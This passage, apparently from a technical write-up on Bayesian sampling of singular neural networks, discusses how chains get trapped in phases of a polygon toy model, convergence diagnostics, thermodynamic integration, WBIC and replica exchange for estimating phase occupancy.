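The time needed here grows only in proportion to $n$, and better samplers reduce it considerably. A method that keeps moving in one direction, such as NUTS, could cover the same distance in a few dozen gradient steps. But the sampler has to use one step size across the whole space. Chen and colleagues point out that the modes in the polygon network are surfaces with different numbers of free directions, and that the pentagon has more than the hexagon.

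### Which unvisited regions matter

A chain can miss part of parameter space without failing. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with all their weights, leaves its predictions unchanged on every dataset. If the prior also treats the two arrangements alike, they have equal posterior probability and are equally easy to leave for other phases. A chain that stays among one set of copies therefore gives the same occupancy, on average, as a chain that visits them all. The copies matter only if an analyst compares phases by computing the weight of one copy of each. The analyst then has to multiply each weight by that phase's number of copies, which for 144 pentagons and 120 hexagons adds 0.18 nats in favour of the pentagons.

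Missing an inequivalent phase is far more serious, because that phase could hold any share of the posterior mass, including nearly all of it. Draws from the phases the chain did visit do not bound the resulting error.

Some apparent copies are not exact. The six kinds of pentagon have equal losses only in the long run, so a chain that visits only a badly fitting kind will underestimate the pentagons' weight, even though the order parameter labels every draw correctly.

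### Crossings, not draws, carry the information

A two-state model shows how much a chain reveals about occupancy. Suppose that a chain in phase A moves to B with probability $a$ at each draw, and a chain in B moves back with probability $b$. In the long run the flows in the two directions balance, so $\pi_A a=\pi_B b$ and

$$\pi_A=\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

The correlation between the phase labels of two draws $k$ steps apart is $(1-a-b)^k$. If switching is rare, this correlation dies away slowly, and $N$ draws estimate $\pi_A$ only about as well as

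$$N_{\text{eff}}=N\,\frac{a+b}{2-a-b}\approx \frac{N(a+b)}{2}$$

independent ones. The expected number of crossings, counting both directions, is $C=2Nab/(a+b)$. Substituting this into the variance of the estimated share gives a simple rule for the log-odds:

$$\text{standard error of }\log\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B}\approx\frac{2}{\sqrt C}\ \text{nats}.$$

Neither $N$ nor the occupancy appears in the rule. With $a=0.001$ and $b=0.003$, the true share of A is 75 per cent, but in 10,000 draws the chain crosses between phases only about 15 times. Those draws are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, so the standard error is 0.5 nats, or about 10 percentage points. Saving the chain's state twice as often would double the number of draws but not reduce the error.

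The rule also shows how long a chain must run to locate a transition. In the polygon network, the predicted log-odds change by about 0.018 nats per data point near the transition from pentagon to hexagon. Locating that transition to within 10 data points on one dataset therefore requires a standard error of 0.18 nats. To reach that, the chain must cross between the phases about 120 times at a nearby sample size.

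The approximation fails when the chain crosses very few times, and if it never crosses, there is no estimate. If a chain starts in A and stays there for $N$ draws, $a$ is probably below about $3/N$. But occupancy depends on the ratio of $a$ to $b$, and a chain that never enters B provides no information about $b$. A long stay in A is equally compatible with A holding 99 per cent of the posterior and with B holding 99 per cent behind a high barrier.

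### The failure at 4,000 data points

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when sampling at $n=4{,}000$. Most of the six chains began in the 5⁺-gon phase, the pentagon with one positive bias, and rarely left it. Only one of these reached the hexagon. Another chain spent many iterations in a very narrow band of loss. The measured share of hexagons depended mostly on how many chains had started in the hexagon phase.

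For comparison, the free-energy formula predicts that the hexagon holds practically all the probability at $n=4{,}000$. Its better fit gives it a 54-nat advantage over the 5⁺-gon, and the prior reduces that advantage by less than 3 nats. Their learning coefficients are equal. The prediction would be the same if the sampler had used half the loss.

If six chains of equal length never cross between phases, the share of samples in each phase can only be a multiple of one sixth (0, 17, 33, 50, 67, 83 or 100 per cent). The value depends on which phase each chain is in after its random start and burn-in. Averaging over many datasets would make the result smoother, and could give it a small standard error, but would not make it more accurate, because the average would converge on the fraction of starts that lead to each phase.

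The bound on escape times makes the trapping plausible. One way out of the 5⁺-gon is to lower its positive bias to zero, which leads to the ordinary pentagon. The loss rises steadily by 1/144 along this route, or 28 nats at $n=4{,}000$. The ordinary pentagon occupies more volume, with a learning coefficient lower by 1.5, which offsets about 12 of those nats. If we ignore the remaining constants, the 5⁺-gon holds about 4.6 million times as much probability as the pentagon. A chain that starts from a typical draw in the 5⁺-gon would then have at most about a 0.1 per cent chance of visiting the pentagon in 5,000 iterations. At $n=1{,}000$ the same calculation favours the ordinary pentagon, so the 5⁺-gon is not a trap there.

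This calculation covers only one exit, and a chain might also go straight to the hexagon by growing its sixth arrow. It also uses the undivided loss. With half the loss, the difference is only 1.4 nats before constants, and the strength of the trap would depend largely on those constants.

### R-hat and effective sample size

Chen and colleagues found the failure by plotting the loss and phase of every draw and comparing chains by eye. The usual numerical check is R-hat, which compares the spread between chains with the spread within them. For a quantity computed at every draw, let $V$ be the variance of the chains' means and $U$ the average variance within a chain. Then for chains of $N$ draws

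$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}+\frac{V}{U}}.$$

If all the chains sample the same distribution, $V$ is small and $\hat R$ is close to 1. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) cites an argument that the traditional cut-off of 1.1 is too lenient, and a recommendation to run at least four chains and require $\hat R < 1.01$. It also warns that $\hat R$ and its variants can fail to reveal poor mixing.

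The effective sample size measures correlation between draws. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between values $k$ draws apart,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho_k}.$$

For the two-state chain this reproduces the earlier formula. Both diagnostics apply to one quantity at a time, so the choice of quantity matters.

Raw weights are a poor choice for comparing chains, because chains in equivalent copies of the same solution appear to disagree. The tutorial *Bayesian neural networks via MCMC* (2023) reports much larger R-hat values for a neural network's weights than for a linear model's, using five chains of 5,000 draws each. It attributes this mostly to the posterior having several modes, some of which could be such copies.

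Using the loss avoids that false alarm, and it works well when the phases fit the data differently. Suppose one of six chains is stuck in the hexagon at $n=4{,}000$ and the other five are in the 5⁺-gon. The losses of the two phases then differ by almost 19 within-chain standard deviations, so R-hat is about 7.7. The loss is much less useful when the phases fit about equally well. If one chain were stuck in the ordinary pentagon at $n=600$ and the other five were in the 5⁺-gon, R-hat for the loss would be only about 1.07, low enough to pass the old cut-off.

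An analyst should therefore also compute both diagnostics on a phase indicator, which equals 1 for a draw in the phase and 0 otherwise. For the stuck pentagon chains, the indicator never changes within a chain but differs between chains, so $U$ is zero and R-hat is infinite. The effective sample size can also differ widely between quantities. In the two-state example with 15 crossings, the indicator has an effective sample size of 20. If the two phases had the same distribution of losses, and losses more than about ten draws apart were nearly uncorrelated, the loss would have an effective sample size of around 1,000.

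Neither diagnostic can detect a phase that every chain has missed. If all the chains stay in A and explore it well, their mean losses agree, and the loss has an R-hat of 1.00 and a large effective sample size. The indicator is the same for every draw, so both formulas give zero divided by zero, which some software may silently skip or report as a pass. The draws look exactly like those of a perfect sampler on a posterior with no phase B, so no other statistic computed from the draws alone could detect B either. This can happen often. If 90 per cent of random starts lead to A, six independent chains will all end up there 53 per cent of the time.

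### Long Langevin runs on deep networks

Sampling is now feasible for networks with millions of weights, but these diagnostics still matter at that size. In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) ran Langevin chains on networks trained to tell cars from planes in small images. In one difficult case, with four hidden layers of 2,500 units, two chains still disagreed after 8 million steps, with an average R-hat of about 1.4 over the predictions for the test images. For two chains, an R-hat of 1.4 corresponds to a difference between their means of about 1.4 within-chain standard deviations.

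They also used a blocking test, which averages successive draws in blocks and estimates the standard error from the block averages. As the blocks get longer, the estimate should level off once the block averages are effectively independent. In the difficult case it never did. This is clear evidence of poor convergence, but not that the two chains were in different phases, since slow movement within a single phase would produce the same result.

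Another experiment by Baglioni and colleagues comes closer to a phase change. In networks with six or more hidden layers and 2.5 training examples per hidden unit in a layer, the chains settled at one level of loss and later dropped abruptly to a lower one. The first state was apparently metastable, meaning that it trapped the chain although another state had more probability, and it could last for millions of updates. When they applied the blocking test separately to the periods before and after the drop, the estimates levelled off in both, so an analyst who stopped the run before the drop would have seen no sign of a problem.

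Four samplers that move in different ways gave consistent results, and the drop became more pronounced in larger networks with proportionally more data, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of one sampler's step size. However, Baglioni and colleagues never saw a chain return to the first state, so in the two-state model their experiment gives information about $a$ but only an upper limit on $b$. It supports the view that the later state holds more probability, but does not show how much more.

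### Does a barrier law describe training times?

If the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height, the same pattern might appear in ordinary training. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a version of this idea based on the Arrhenius law from chemistry, which relates the rate of a reaction to the energy it needs to start. The test used grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later begins to answer new examples correctly.

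Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. The logarithm of the grokking delay rose or fell with the estimated change in free energy as Lakkapragada expected, but the fit explained little of the variation. A second experiment used 60 runs of a toy model of superposition, from the same family as the polygon network. The slope had the opposite sign in this experiment, and it flipped when Lakkapragada used a cruder method to detect transitions. Lakkapragada calls this result inconclusive.

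The experiments are a weak test of the barrier law because they measured the difference in free energy between the start and end of a transition, not the height of the barrier between them. Two phases can differ greatly in free energy with only a low barrier between them. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating the barriers as future work. The paper also defines the free-energy change as the earlier value minus the later one and takes it to be negative, but free energy is supposed to fall during the transition, which would make this change positive. The expected direction of the slope is therefore unclear. Leaving out the 332 runs that did not grok may also have removed many of the longest delays.

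### The dispute over Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Researchers disagree about whether the best available samplers cover the posterior of a realistic network. Most of the disagreement is about Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the family of methods that includes NUTS. These methods give the parameters a random momentum, follow the resulting motion across the loss surface for many steps, and then accept or reject the endpoint.

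*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) argues that Markov chains mix well in the ways that matter for prediction. It computed R-hat separately for the networks' weights and for their predictions on test data. For predictions, R-hat was below 1.1 for 91 per cent of values on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on the film-review dataset IMDB. Most weights also had small values, but some had very large ones, so the chains were sampling different distributions over the weights. The paper concludes that the posterior contains connected regions with very varied predictions, which a single chain can travel through. Many different weights give the same predictions, so the weights can be expected to differ somewhat between chains even with a good sampler.

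*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-examined three of the released CIFAR-10 chains and reached a less favourable conclusion about their predictions. It measured how often all three chains gave the same answer on images with various kinds of corruption, and compared this with artificial chains made by resampling the draws of the first chain. The artificial chains agreed on more than 94 per cent of images in every case. The real chains agreed less often and appeared to be exploring different parts of the space of predictions, which their accuracy on the corrupted images also suggested. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the real chains, because resampled chains share many draws and would agree closely even if the original chain had mixed slowly. Still, the result is evidence against full coverage that does not depend on the weights.

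If a correct sampler crosses between solutions often enough, it spends the right proportion of its time in each, including more time in the larger ones. Good mixing in predictions is therefore some evidence that the chains weight the solutions correctly. A greater danger than wrong proportions is that all three chains miss the same solutions, which neither set of R-hat values can rule out.

Both tests also measure the wrong quantity for determining occupancy. Weights can disagree because of harmless symmetries. Networks that make the same predictions may compute them in different ways, and those differences may be the phases of interest. The chains may be good enough for averaging predictions, but to use them for occupancy, an analyst would need an order parameter that separates the network's inequivalent solutions and a count of how often each chain crosses between them.

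## Thermodynamic integration: computing the weight of each phase

The occupancy formula depends only on the local free energy of each phase. Thermodynamic integration computes these free energies one at a time, using the average energy within each phase at a series of temperatures. No chain has to cross between phases, so a high barrier between them is not a problem.

### From average energies to a free energy

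Put a general inverse temperature into the definition of the local free energy:

$$F_\alpha(\beta)=-\log\int_{W_\alpha}\exp(-n\beta L_n(w))\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\beta$ brings a factor of $nL_n(w)$ into the integral, and the logarithm divides the result by the original integral. The derivative is therefore an average:

$$\frac{dF_\alpha}{d\beta}=\mathbb{E}^{\alpha}_{\beta}[nL_n].$$

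The average runs over the tempered posterior inside the phase, so a Markov chain that stays in the phase can estimate it. Integrating from $\beta=0$ to $\beta=1$ gives

$$F_\alpha(1)=-\log\Phi_\alpha+\int_0^1\mathbb{E}^{\alpha}_{\beta}[nL_n]\,d\beta,$$

where $\Phi_\alpha$ is the prior probability of the region. For the whole parameter space $\Phi=1$, which leaves the usual identity $F=\int_0^1\mathbb{E}_\beta[nL_n]\,d\beta$. For a single phase the first term matters. If a region holds 1 per cent of the prior, leaving the term out lowers its free energy by 4.6 nats and makes the phase look 100 times too probable.

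### Why most temperatures must lie near zero

Differentiating the approximate formula for the tempered free energy gives $\mathbb{E}^{\alpha}_{\beta}[nL_n]\approx nL_\alpha+\lambda_\alpha/\beta$. Its integral from $1/n$ to 1 is

$$\int_{1/n}^{1}\left(nL_\alpha+\frac{\lambda_\alpha}{\beta}\right)d\beta=(n-1)L_\alpha+\lambda_\alpha\log n,$$

which recovers the two leading terms of the free energy. Below $\beta=1/n$ the approximation fails, because $\lambda_\alpha/\beta$ grows without limit while the true average energy can't exceed its value under the prior. That last stretch adds at most the average loss under the prior, so it belongs to the constant $c_\alpha$.

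Every doubling of $\beta$ contributes the same amount, $\lambda_\alpha\log 2$, to the logarithmic term. At $n=600$, nearly two thirds of the term comes from $\beta$ below 0.1, where a ladder of ten equal steps has only one step. In 2008, Friel and Pettitt proposed a widely used remedy that sets the temperatures (the "rungs") at $\beta_i=(i/K)^5$, which puts half of them below 0.031.

A vague prior makes the curve even steeper near $\beta=0$. Friel, Hurn and Wyse (2014), in *Improving power posterior estimation of statistical evidence*, fitted mixtures of three and four Gaussians to the velocities of 82 galaxies. The average log-likelihood was around $-430{,}000$ at $\beta=0$, but the log evidence (minus the free energy) was about $-229$. Almost all of the energy drop occurs at temperatures that an evenly spaced ladder would skip.

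### Adding up the rungs

The simplest way to approximate the integral is the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring rungs with straight lines. The true curve lies below those lines, so the rule overestimates the free energy. If each rung has twice the $\beta$ of the one before, the rule gives $0.75\lambda_\alpha$ per step instead of the exact $0.693\lambda_\alpha$. Over the roughly nine doublings between $1/600$ and 1, the error for the hexagon, with $\lambda=8.5$, is about 4.5 nats. Most of this error cancels if we use the same ladder for the pentagon, but about 0.8 nats remain in the free energy difference between the two phases.

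Friel and colleagues reduce the error at almost no cost by using the slope of the curve. The derivative of the average energy with respect to $\beta$ is minus the variance of the energy, which the analyst can compute from the same draws. If $E_i$ and $V_i$ are the mean and variance of the energy at rung $i$, the corrected rule is

$$F\approx\sum_i\left[\frac{\beta_{i+1}-\beta_i}{2}(E_i+E_{i+1})+\frac{(\beta_{i+1}-\beta_i)^2}{12}(V_{i+1}-V_i)\right].$$

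On the doubling ladder, this makes the error about ten times smaller. Friel and colleagues saw a similar gain on real data. They modelled the strength of 42 pine specimens with a linear model whose evidence has an exact formula. The correction cut the average error from 0.66 to 0.10 nats with ten steps, and from 0.16 to 0.004 nats with twenty. It added less than 1 per cent to the running time.

They also place rungs adaptively. The average energy can only fall as $\beta$ rises, so step functions through the rungs give an upper and a lower bound on the integral. Each new rung goes where the gap between the bounds is widest. These bounds cover only the error from using a finite number of temperatures. For the three-component galaxy mixture, they were still 2 nats apart after 200 rungs.

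Stepping-stone sampling avoids the numerical integral altogether. It writes the marginal likelihood as a product of ratios between neighbouring rungs, and estimates each ratio from draws at the lower $\beta$:

$$\frac{Z(\beta_{i+1})}{Z(\beta_i)}=\mathbb{E}_{\beta_i}\!\left[\exp\{-(\beta_{i+1}-\beta_i)\,nL_n\}\right].$$

This identity holds however far apart the rungs are, but wide gaps make the average noisier because a few low-energy draws dominate it. In a logistic regression on diabetes among 532 Pima women, Friel and colleagues found that the plain trapezoid rule with ten steps was off by about 4 nats, while stepping-stone sampling from the same kind of ladder was off by about 0.02 nats.

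The method was more sensitive to poor convergence, though. With 100 adaptively placed rungs, its average error rose to about 0.1 nats. Most of that error disappeared when Friel and colleagues ran the chains ten times longer, even though the shorter chains had looked fine on inspection.

### WBIC: a single temperature

The average energy falls steadily with $\beta$, so it equals the free energy at exactly one inverse temperature, $\beta^*$. Setting $nL_\alpha+\lambda_\alpha/\beta$ equal to $nL_\alpha+\lambda_\alpha\log n$ suggests $\beta^*\approx1/\log n$. Watanabe proved that $\beta^*\log n$ does converge to 1 as $n$ grows, in singular models as well as regular ones. His widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, WBIC, is the average energy at that temperature:

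$$\mathrm{WBIC}=\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[nL_n],\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\log n}.$$

WBIC remains popular because it needs only one chain instead of a ladder of temperatures. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026), for example, uses it in place of thermodynamic integration to score causal graphs, and describes the equality at $1/\log n$ as exact, although it is only asymptotic. WBIC recovers the $\lambda\log n$ term but not the constant, and near a transition a difference of a few nats in the constant can decide which phase has more probability.

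The practical test came from Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2016), in *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, who compared WBIC with exact answers and with thermodynamic integration, which they call the power posterior method. Their first model had a single unknown mean, a Gaussian prior and known noise. WBIC usually overestimated the evidence, and the error grew as the prior became wider. The exact formulas for this model explain why. For large $n$, WBIC overstates the log evidence by

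$$\tfrac12\log v+\frac{(m-\bar y)^2}{2v},$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the prior mean and variance and $\bar y$ is the average of the data. This is the part of the free energy that depends on the prior density at the solution, and WBIC leaves it out. With $v=1{,}000$ and a correctly centred prior, the error is about 3.5 nats, and more data won't reduce it.

The regressions on the pine and Pima data show how much of the error remains when the analyst only wants to compare two models. The table gives WBIC's error in log evidence, in nats. A "unit information" prior carries about as much information as a single observation.

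| Data and prior | Error, model 1 | Error, model 2 | Error in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine, original prior | +1.79 | +1.86 | +0.07 |
| Pine, unit information prior | −3.81 | −4.61 | −0.80 |
| Pima, vague prior | +5.74 | +6.36 | +0.62 |
| Pima, unit information prior | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The errors mostly cancel, but not reliably. In the pine data with the original prior, the correct inverse temperature was about 0.19, whereas WBIC uses $1/\log 42=0.27$. Thermodynamic integration wasn't exact either. On the Pima data with the vague prior, it underestimated the evidence by about 4 nats, the same error as the uncorrected ten-step ladder, and took about eleven times as long as WBIC. Friel and colleagues also simulated data from three well-separated Gaussians, a singular case of the kind WBIC was designed for, and WBIC again tended to exceed the estimate from a 40-step ladder.

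Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, attributes the excess to the singular fluctuation, which can be estimated from how much each data point's log-likelihood varies between draws. Subtracting it from the estimated log evidence reduced the average error from 1.03 to 0.44 nats in a two-Gaussian mixture with 200 observations. But the correction is designed to recover only the two leading terms. In the model with one unknown mean, the correction is close to half a nat for any prior, although the actual error depends on the prior.

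WBIC is therefore a risky way to find the crossing between the pentagon and the hexagon, because it leaves out the prior terms, which move the predicted crossing by more than 150 data points. Its temperature is also a problem. At $n=600$, WBIC samples a posterior about as broad as one based on 94 data points, and Chen and colleagues already found many unrecognisable draws below $n=400$. The full integral passes through the same temperatures, but its identity is exact whether or not the draws there resemble polygons.

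### Confining the calculation to one phase

The most direct way to keep a chain inside a phase is a hard boundary. The sampler computes the order parameter for each proposed point and rejects any point outside the phase's region. If the regions partition the whole parameter space, the phases' shares of the prior add up to 1 and the phase integrals add up to $Z_n$. The fraction of prior draws that land in a phase's region is an estimate of its share, $\Phi_\alpha$. If 100 of 10,000 draws land there, the standard error of $\log\Phi_\alpha$ is about 0.1 nats.

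Evolutionary biologists have a problem with the same structure. Fourment, Magee and colleagues (2018), in *19 Dubious Ways to Compute the Marginal Likelihood of a Phylogenetic Tree*, treated each possible branching pattern of a family tree as a separate model with its own branch lengths. They computed each tree's marginal likelihood and divided it by the total to get the tree's posterior probability. They checked these probabilities against ordinary MCMC runs that moved between trees, using ten chains of a billion iterations each.

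On five datasets of 25 to 50 species, thermodynamic integration and stepping-stone sampling with 50 temperatures mostly reproduced the reference probabilities well. Fourment and colleagues measured accuracy by the probability of each split, a division of the species into two groups, and counted a typical error below 0.01 as good. This is strong evidence that computing each phase's free energy separately can replace counting draws. But trees are an easy case, because a chain that never changes the tree can't leave its phase. The list of trees also came from the reference runs, and a free-energy calculation can't find a phase that is missing from the list.

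The most accurate of the 19 methods never visited the prior. It started from a reference distribution $g(w)$, a normalised density fitted to the posterior draws, and moved along the path

$$q_t(w)=\left[\exp(-nL_n(w))\,\varphi(w)\right]^t g(w)^{1-t}.$$

Vitoratou and Ntzoufras (2013), in *Thermodynamic assessment of probability distribution divergencies and Bayesian model comparison*, give the matching integral:

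$$\log Z=\int_0^1\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\log\frac{\exp(-nL_n(w))\,\varphi(w)}{g(w)}\right]dt.$$

If $g$ resembles the posterior within the phase, the integrand hardly changes along the path and a few rungs are enough. Choosing $g$ is harder in a singular model. A Gaussian centred on one hexagon covers only a short arc of the ring of rotated hexagons, so the chain has to spread around the rest of the ring as $t$ approaches 1. For the pentagon, $g$ should also cover the range over which the spare arrow and its bias can vary.

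Even with a reference distribution, a chain can escape its phase near the posterior end of the path if the barrier is low. *Agnostic calculation of atomic free energies with the descriptor density of states* (2025) describes a scheme physicists use for crystals that starts from a harmonic reference, in which every atom behaves as if attached to springs, and adds a "blocking" constraint that stops trajectories from escaping a metastable crystal phase.

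A softer alternative multiplies the posterior by a Gaussian weight around the solution $w^*$. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) does this for networks that solve differential equations, then takes the average energy at $\beta=1/\log n$, as in WBIC. The weight is smooth, so gradient-based samplers can use it, but the result covers only a neighbourhood of $w^*$, not the whole phase. In the polygon network, the ring of rotated hexagons has a circumference of about 20 in parameter space. A Gaussian weight with a standard deviation of 1 would keep roughly an eighth of the ring, which raises the free energy by 2.1 nats. The loss is similar for the pentagon's ring, so most of it cancels when the two phases are compared. The pentagon also has spare directions with no counterpart in the hexagon, and the loss along them doesn't cancel.

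### When the hot chain leaks out

Without a boundary, a chain that starts in phase A stays there at low temperatures and wanders off at high ones. Suppose it samples only A for $\beta$ above some value $\beta_c$, and the whole tempered posterior below it. The upper part of the integral then gives the change in A's free energy, while the lower part gives the free energy of the entire space. The sum is

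$$\hat F_A=F_A(1)+\log\pi_A(\beta_c),$$

where $\pi_A(\beta_c)$ is A's occupancy at the temperature where the leak begins. The logarithm is negative, so the estimate is too low. If A held 1 per cent of the probability at that temperature, its free energy would come out 4.6 nats too low, and A would look 100 times too probable at $\beta=1$.

The mistake can't be detected from the final number. The energy curve may look smooth, since the phases can have similar energies at high temperature, and repeated runs will agree if they all leak at about the same point. The analyst therefore has to record the order parameter at every rung. An unrestricted ladder also causes problems wherever the posterior changes phase abruptly with temperature.

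A leak can be useful if the chain mixes well at $\beta_c$. The analyst can count draws there to measure the odds, and then integrate only the difference in average energy between the phases:

$$\log\frac{\pi_A(1)}{\pi_B(1)}=\log\frac{\pi_A(\beta_c)}{\pi_B(\beta_c)}+\int_{\beta_c}^{1}\left(\mathbb{E}^{B}_{\beta}[nL_n]-\mathbb{E}^{A}_{\beta}[nL_n]\right)d\beta.$$

This version needs neither the prior probabilities of the regions nor the steep part of the curve near zero. It could have made the polygon experiment work at $n=4{,}000$, although Chen and colleagues did not try it. At $\beta=0.15$, the tempered posterior resembles an ordinary posterior with 600 data points. At that size, their chains did move between phases, and the pentagon and hexagon had similar odds. According to the free-energy formula, the integral from 0.15 to 1 would add 67 nats in favour of the hexagon over the ordinary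 pentagon, making the odds too extreme to measure by counting draws.

A chain can stay inside a region and still sample it poorly. For example, a cold chain in the pentagon region may stay with one of the six kinds of pentagon. The safest course is to treat the six kinds as separate phases, compute a free energy for each, and add the six weights.

### A direct path between two posteriors

Computing two large free energies and subtracting them wastes effort if most of their error comes from the high-temperature end. Grzegorczyk, Aderhold and Husmeier (2018), in *Targeting Bayes factors with direct-path non-equilibrium thermodynamic integration*, instead go straight from the posterior of one model to that of another. For models with likelihoods $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a joint prior, the distribution at position $\tau$ on the path is

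$$p_\tau(\theta)\propto p_2(D\mid\theta)^{\tau}\,p_1(D\mid\theta)^{1-\tau}\,p(\theta).$$

The same differentiation as before gives the log ratio of the marginal likelihoods:

$$\log\frac{p_2(D)}{p_1(D)}=\int_0^1\mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[\log\frac{p_2(D\mid\theta)}{p_1(D\mid\theta)}\right]d\tau.$$

Along the whole path, the data influence the parameters that both models share, so the chain never has to explore the full prior of those parameters. Vitoratou and Ntzoufras trace a closely related "model-switch" path to Lartillot and Philippe (2006).

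Grzegorczyk and colleagues take a single draw at each of a very large number of $\tau$ values, which removes nearly all the error from the numerical integral. But with only one draw per value, the chain always lags slightly behind the moving distribution. They also place the $\tau$ values more densely at both ends, since some parameters may move from prior to posterior while others move the opposite way.

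The gains depended on how much the models had in common. On the Pima data, where one model contains the other, the variance of the estimate fell by a factor of 5 to 50. For polynomial models of radiocarbon dates, the factor ranged from 5 to 2,000. For the two pine models, which share only an intercept, the method did about as well as the standard one. It also did not improve the estimate for Gaussian mixtures with three and four components, which share no parameters.

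Applying this to two phases of one network would be an extension, since Grzegorczyk and colleagues compared models, not phases. It can't be done by simply substituting phases for models, because both phases have the same likelihood function and their regions don't overlap. One possibility is to describe each phase by the displacement $u$ from a chosen solution. With $q_A(u)=\exp(-nL_n(w_A+u))\,\varphi(w_A+u)$ and $q_B$ defined likewise around $w_B$, a chain could sample

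$$q_\tau(u)=q_A(u)^{1-\tau}\,q_B(u)^{\tau}$$

over a range of displacements that stays inside both phases. Each step would evaluate two networks, one near each solution, so nothing would have to cross the barrier. The average of $\log q_B(u)-\log q_A(u)$, integrated over $\tau$, would give the log ratio of their weights. Rotated and reordered copies would need separate accounting.

A simple shift works best if the two valleys have similar shapes. The pentagon and hexagon don't, because three directions that are loose in one are stiff in the other. A more flexible map could stretch one valley to match the other, provided the calculation includes the resulting change in volume. *Free energy Estimation on Any State Space* (2026) describes targeted free-energy perturbation, a method from chemistry that learns an invertible map of this kind between two states. It also describes the Bennett acceptance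 ratio, which estimates the free-energy difference between two states using samples from both. The two sets of samples need to overlap, so this estimator would suit neighbouring rungs, or two phases after a good map, better than two phases without one.

### How precise the free energies must be

Near the polygon crossing, the log-odds change by about 0.018 nats per data point, so an error of one nat in the free-energy difference shifts the inferred critical sample size by about 55. Locating the crossing to within 10 data points requires a standard error of about 0.18 nats in the difference. If the errors in the two free energies are independent and equal, each can have a standard error of about 0.13 nats. Both free energies are around 90 nats at $n=600$, so each must be accurate to about 0.14 per cent.

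This is achievable for small models. Friel, Hurn and Wyse used 20 steps, the corrected rule and adaptive rungs on the Pima data, and obtained standard errors of 0.17 to 0.20 nats with 10,000 iterations per rung and about 0.05 to 0.06 nats with 100,000.

The energy variance within a phase is roughly $\lambda/\beta^2$, from which we can estimate how many draws the polygons need. On a ladder that doubles $\beta$ at each of ten rungs, a standard error of 0.18 nats takes about 2,500 effectively independent draws per rung in each phase, or 50,000 in all. Counting occupancies would need about 120 crossings for the same precision, so integration needs fewer draws if a chain takes more than about 400 effective draws to cross. For a given precision, the total number of draws for integration grows like $(\log n)^2$, because the number of rungs and the draws needed at each one both grow like $\log n$.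 The waiting time at a loss barrier, which limits counting, grows exponentially with $n$.

Larger models have larger free energies and more sampling noise, but they may not need the same absolute precision. If two phases differed by 50 in learning coefficient and crossed at $n=460$, the log-odds between them would change by about 0.56 nats per data point there, so an error of one nat would shift the crossing by only about two data points.

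## Changing the temperature to move between phases

Thermodynamic integration avoids crossing the barrier between phases, so the analyst has to know the phases beforehand. Tempering methods use the same ladder of temperatures to let draws move between phases at high temperature, where the posterior is broad, and then cool them to $\beta=1$. This can work well, but it can fail without warning when a narrow phase abruptly takes over from a broad one somewhere along the ladder.

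### Replica exchange

Replica exchange, also known as parallel tempering, runs one Markov chain, or replica, at each rung $\beta_1<\beta_2<\dots<\beta_K=1$. It alternates between two steps:

1. Every replica takes some ordinary sampling steps at its own temperature.
2. The sampler proposes that two neighbouring replicas swap their parameters.

Write $E=nL_n(w)$ for the energy of a replica's current state. The sampler accepts the swap with probability

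$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\left[(\beta_{i+1}-\beta_i)(E_{i+1}-E_i)\right]\right\},$$

the rule in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Parallel Tempering* (2009). If the colder replica (the one with the larger $\beta$) has the higher energy, the swap always goes through. If the replica at $\beta=1$ has energy 30 and the one at $\beta=0.5$ has energy 36, the probability is $e^{-3}$, or 5 per cent. The rule leaves the correct distribution at every rung unchanged, so the draws at $\beta=1$ are still draws from the posterior.

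The unknown normalising constants cancel in this rule, as Jonoska Stojkova and Campbell (2019) point out in *Parallel Tempering via Simulated Tempering Without Normalizing Constants*. In simulated tempering, a related method in which a single chain moves up and down the ladder, they don't cancel, so the method needs an estimate of the free energy at each rung to run well, usually from pilot runs. Replica exchange normally tries swaps only between neighbouring rungs, because the acceptance rate falls exponentially with the gap in $\beta$, according to *Exchange Monte Carlo Method and Application to Spin Glass Simulations*.

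The swaps could help with the polygon network at $n=4{,}000$, where the chains of Chen and colleagues got stuck. Seven rungs from $\beta=0.15$ to 1, each about $\sqrt2$ times the last, would cover the useful range. The hottest replica would move between pentagons and hexagons, as chains do at 600 data points. If it holds a hexagon and its colder neighbour holds a pentagon, and both are at their average energies, the sampler is certain to accept the swap. In the reverse case, with the hexagon already on the colder rung, the sampler accepts only about 1 per cent of proposals. The share of hexagons would therefore rise from around half at the hottest rung to nearly 100 per cent at the coldest.

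A high swap rate alone does not make the sampler efficient. The cold chain provides new information about occupancy only when a state travels to the hot end, changes phase there and comes back. The analyst should count these round trips, as with the crossings of a single chain. The order in which swaps are proposed affects how long a round trip takes. *Sequential Exchange Monte Carlo* (Nabika, Nagata and colleagues, 2025) compares two schemes that divide the neighbouring pairs into an even and an odd set. A round trip over $K$ rungs takes time of order $K^2$ if the sampler picks a set at random each time, but of order $K$ if it strictly alternates between the sets.

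### How closely to space the temperatures

Neighbouring replicas must have overlapping energies, or they will hardly ever swap. In a singular model, the learning coefficient determines how much they overlap.

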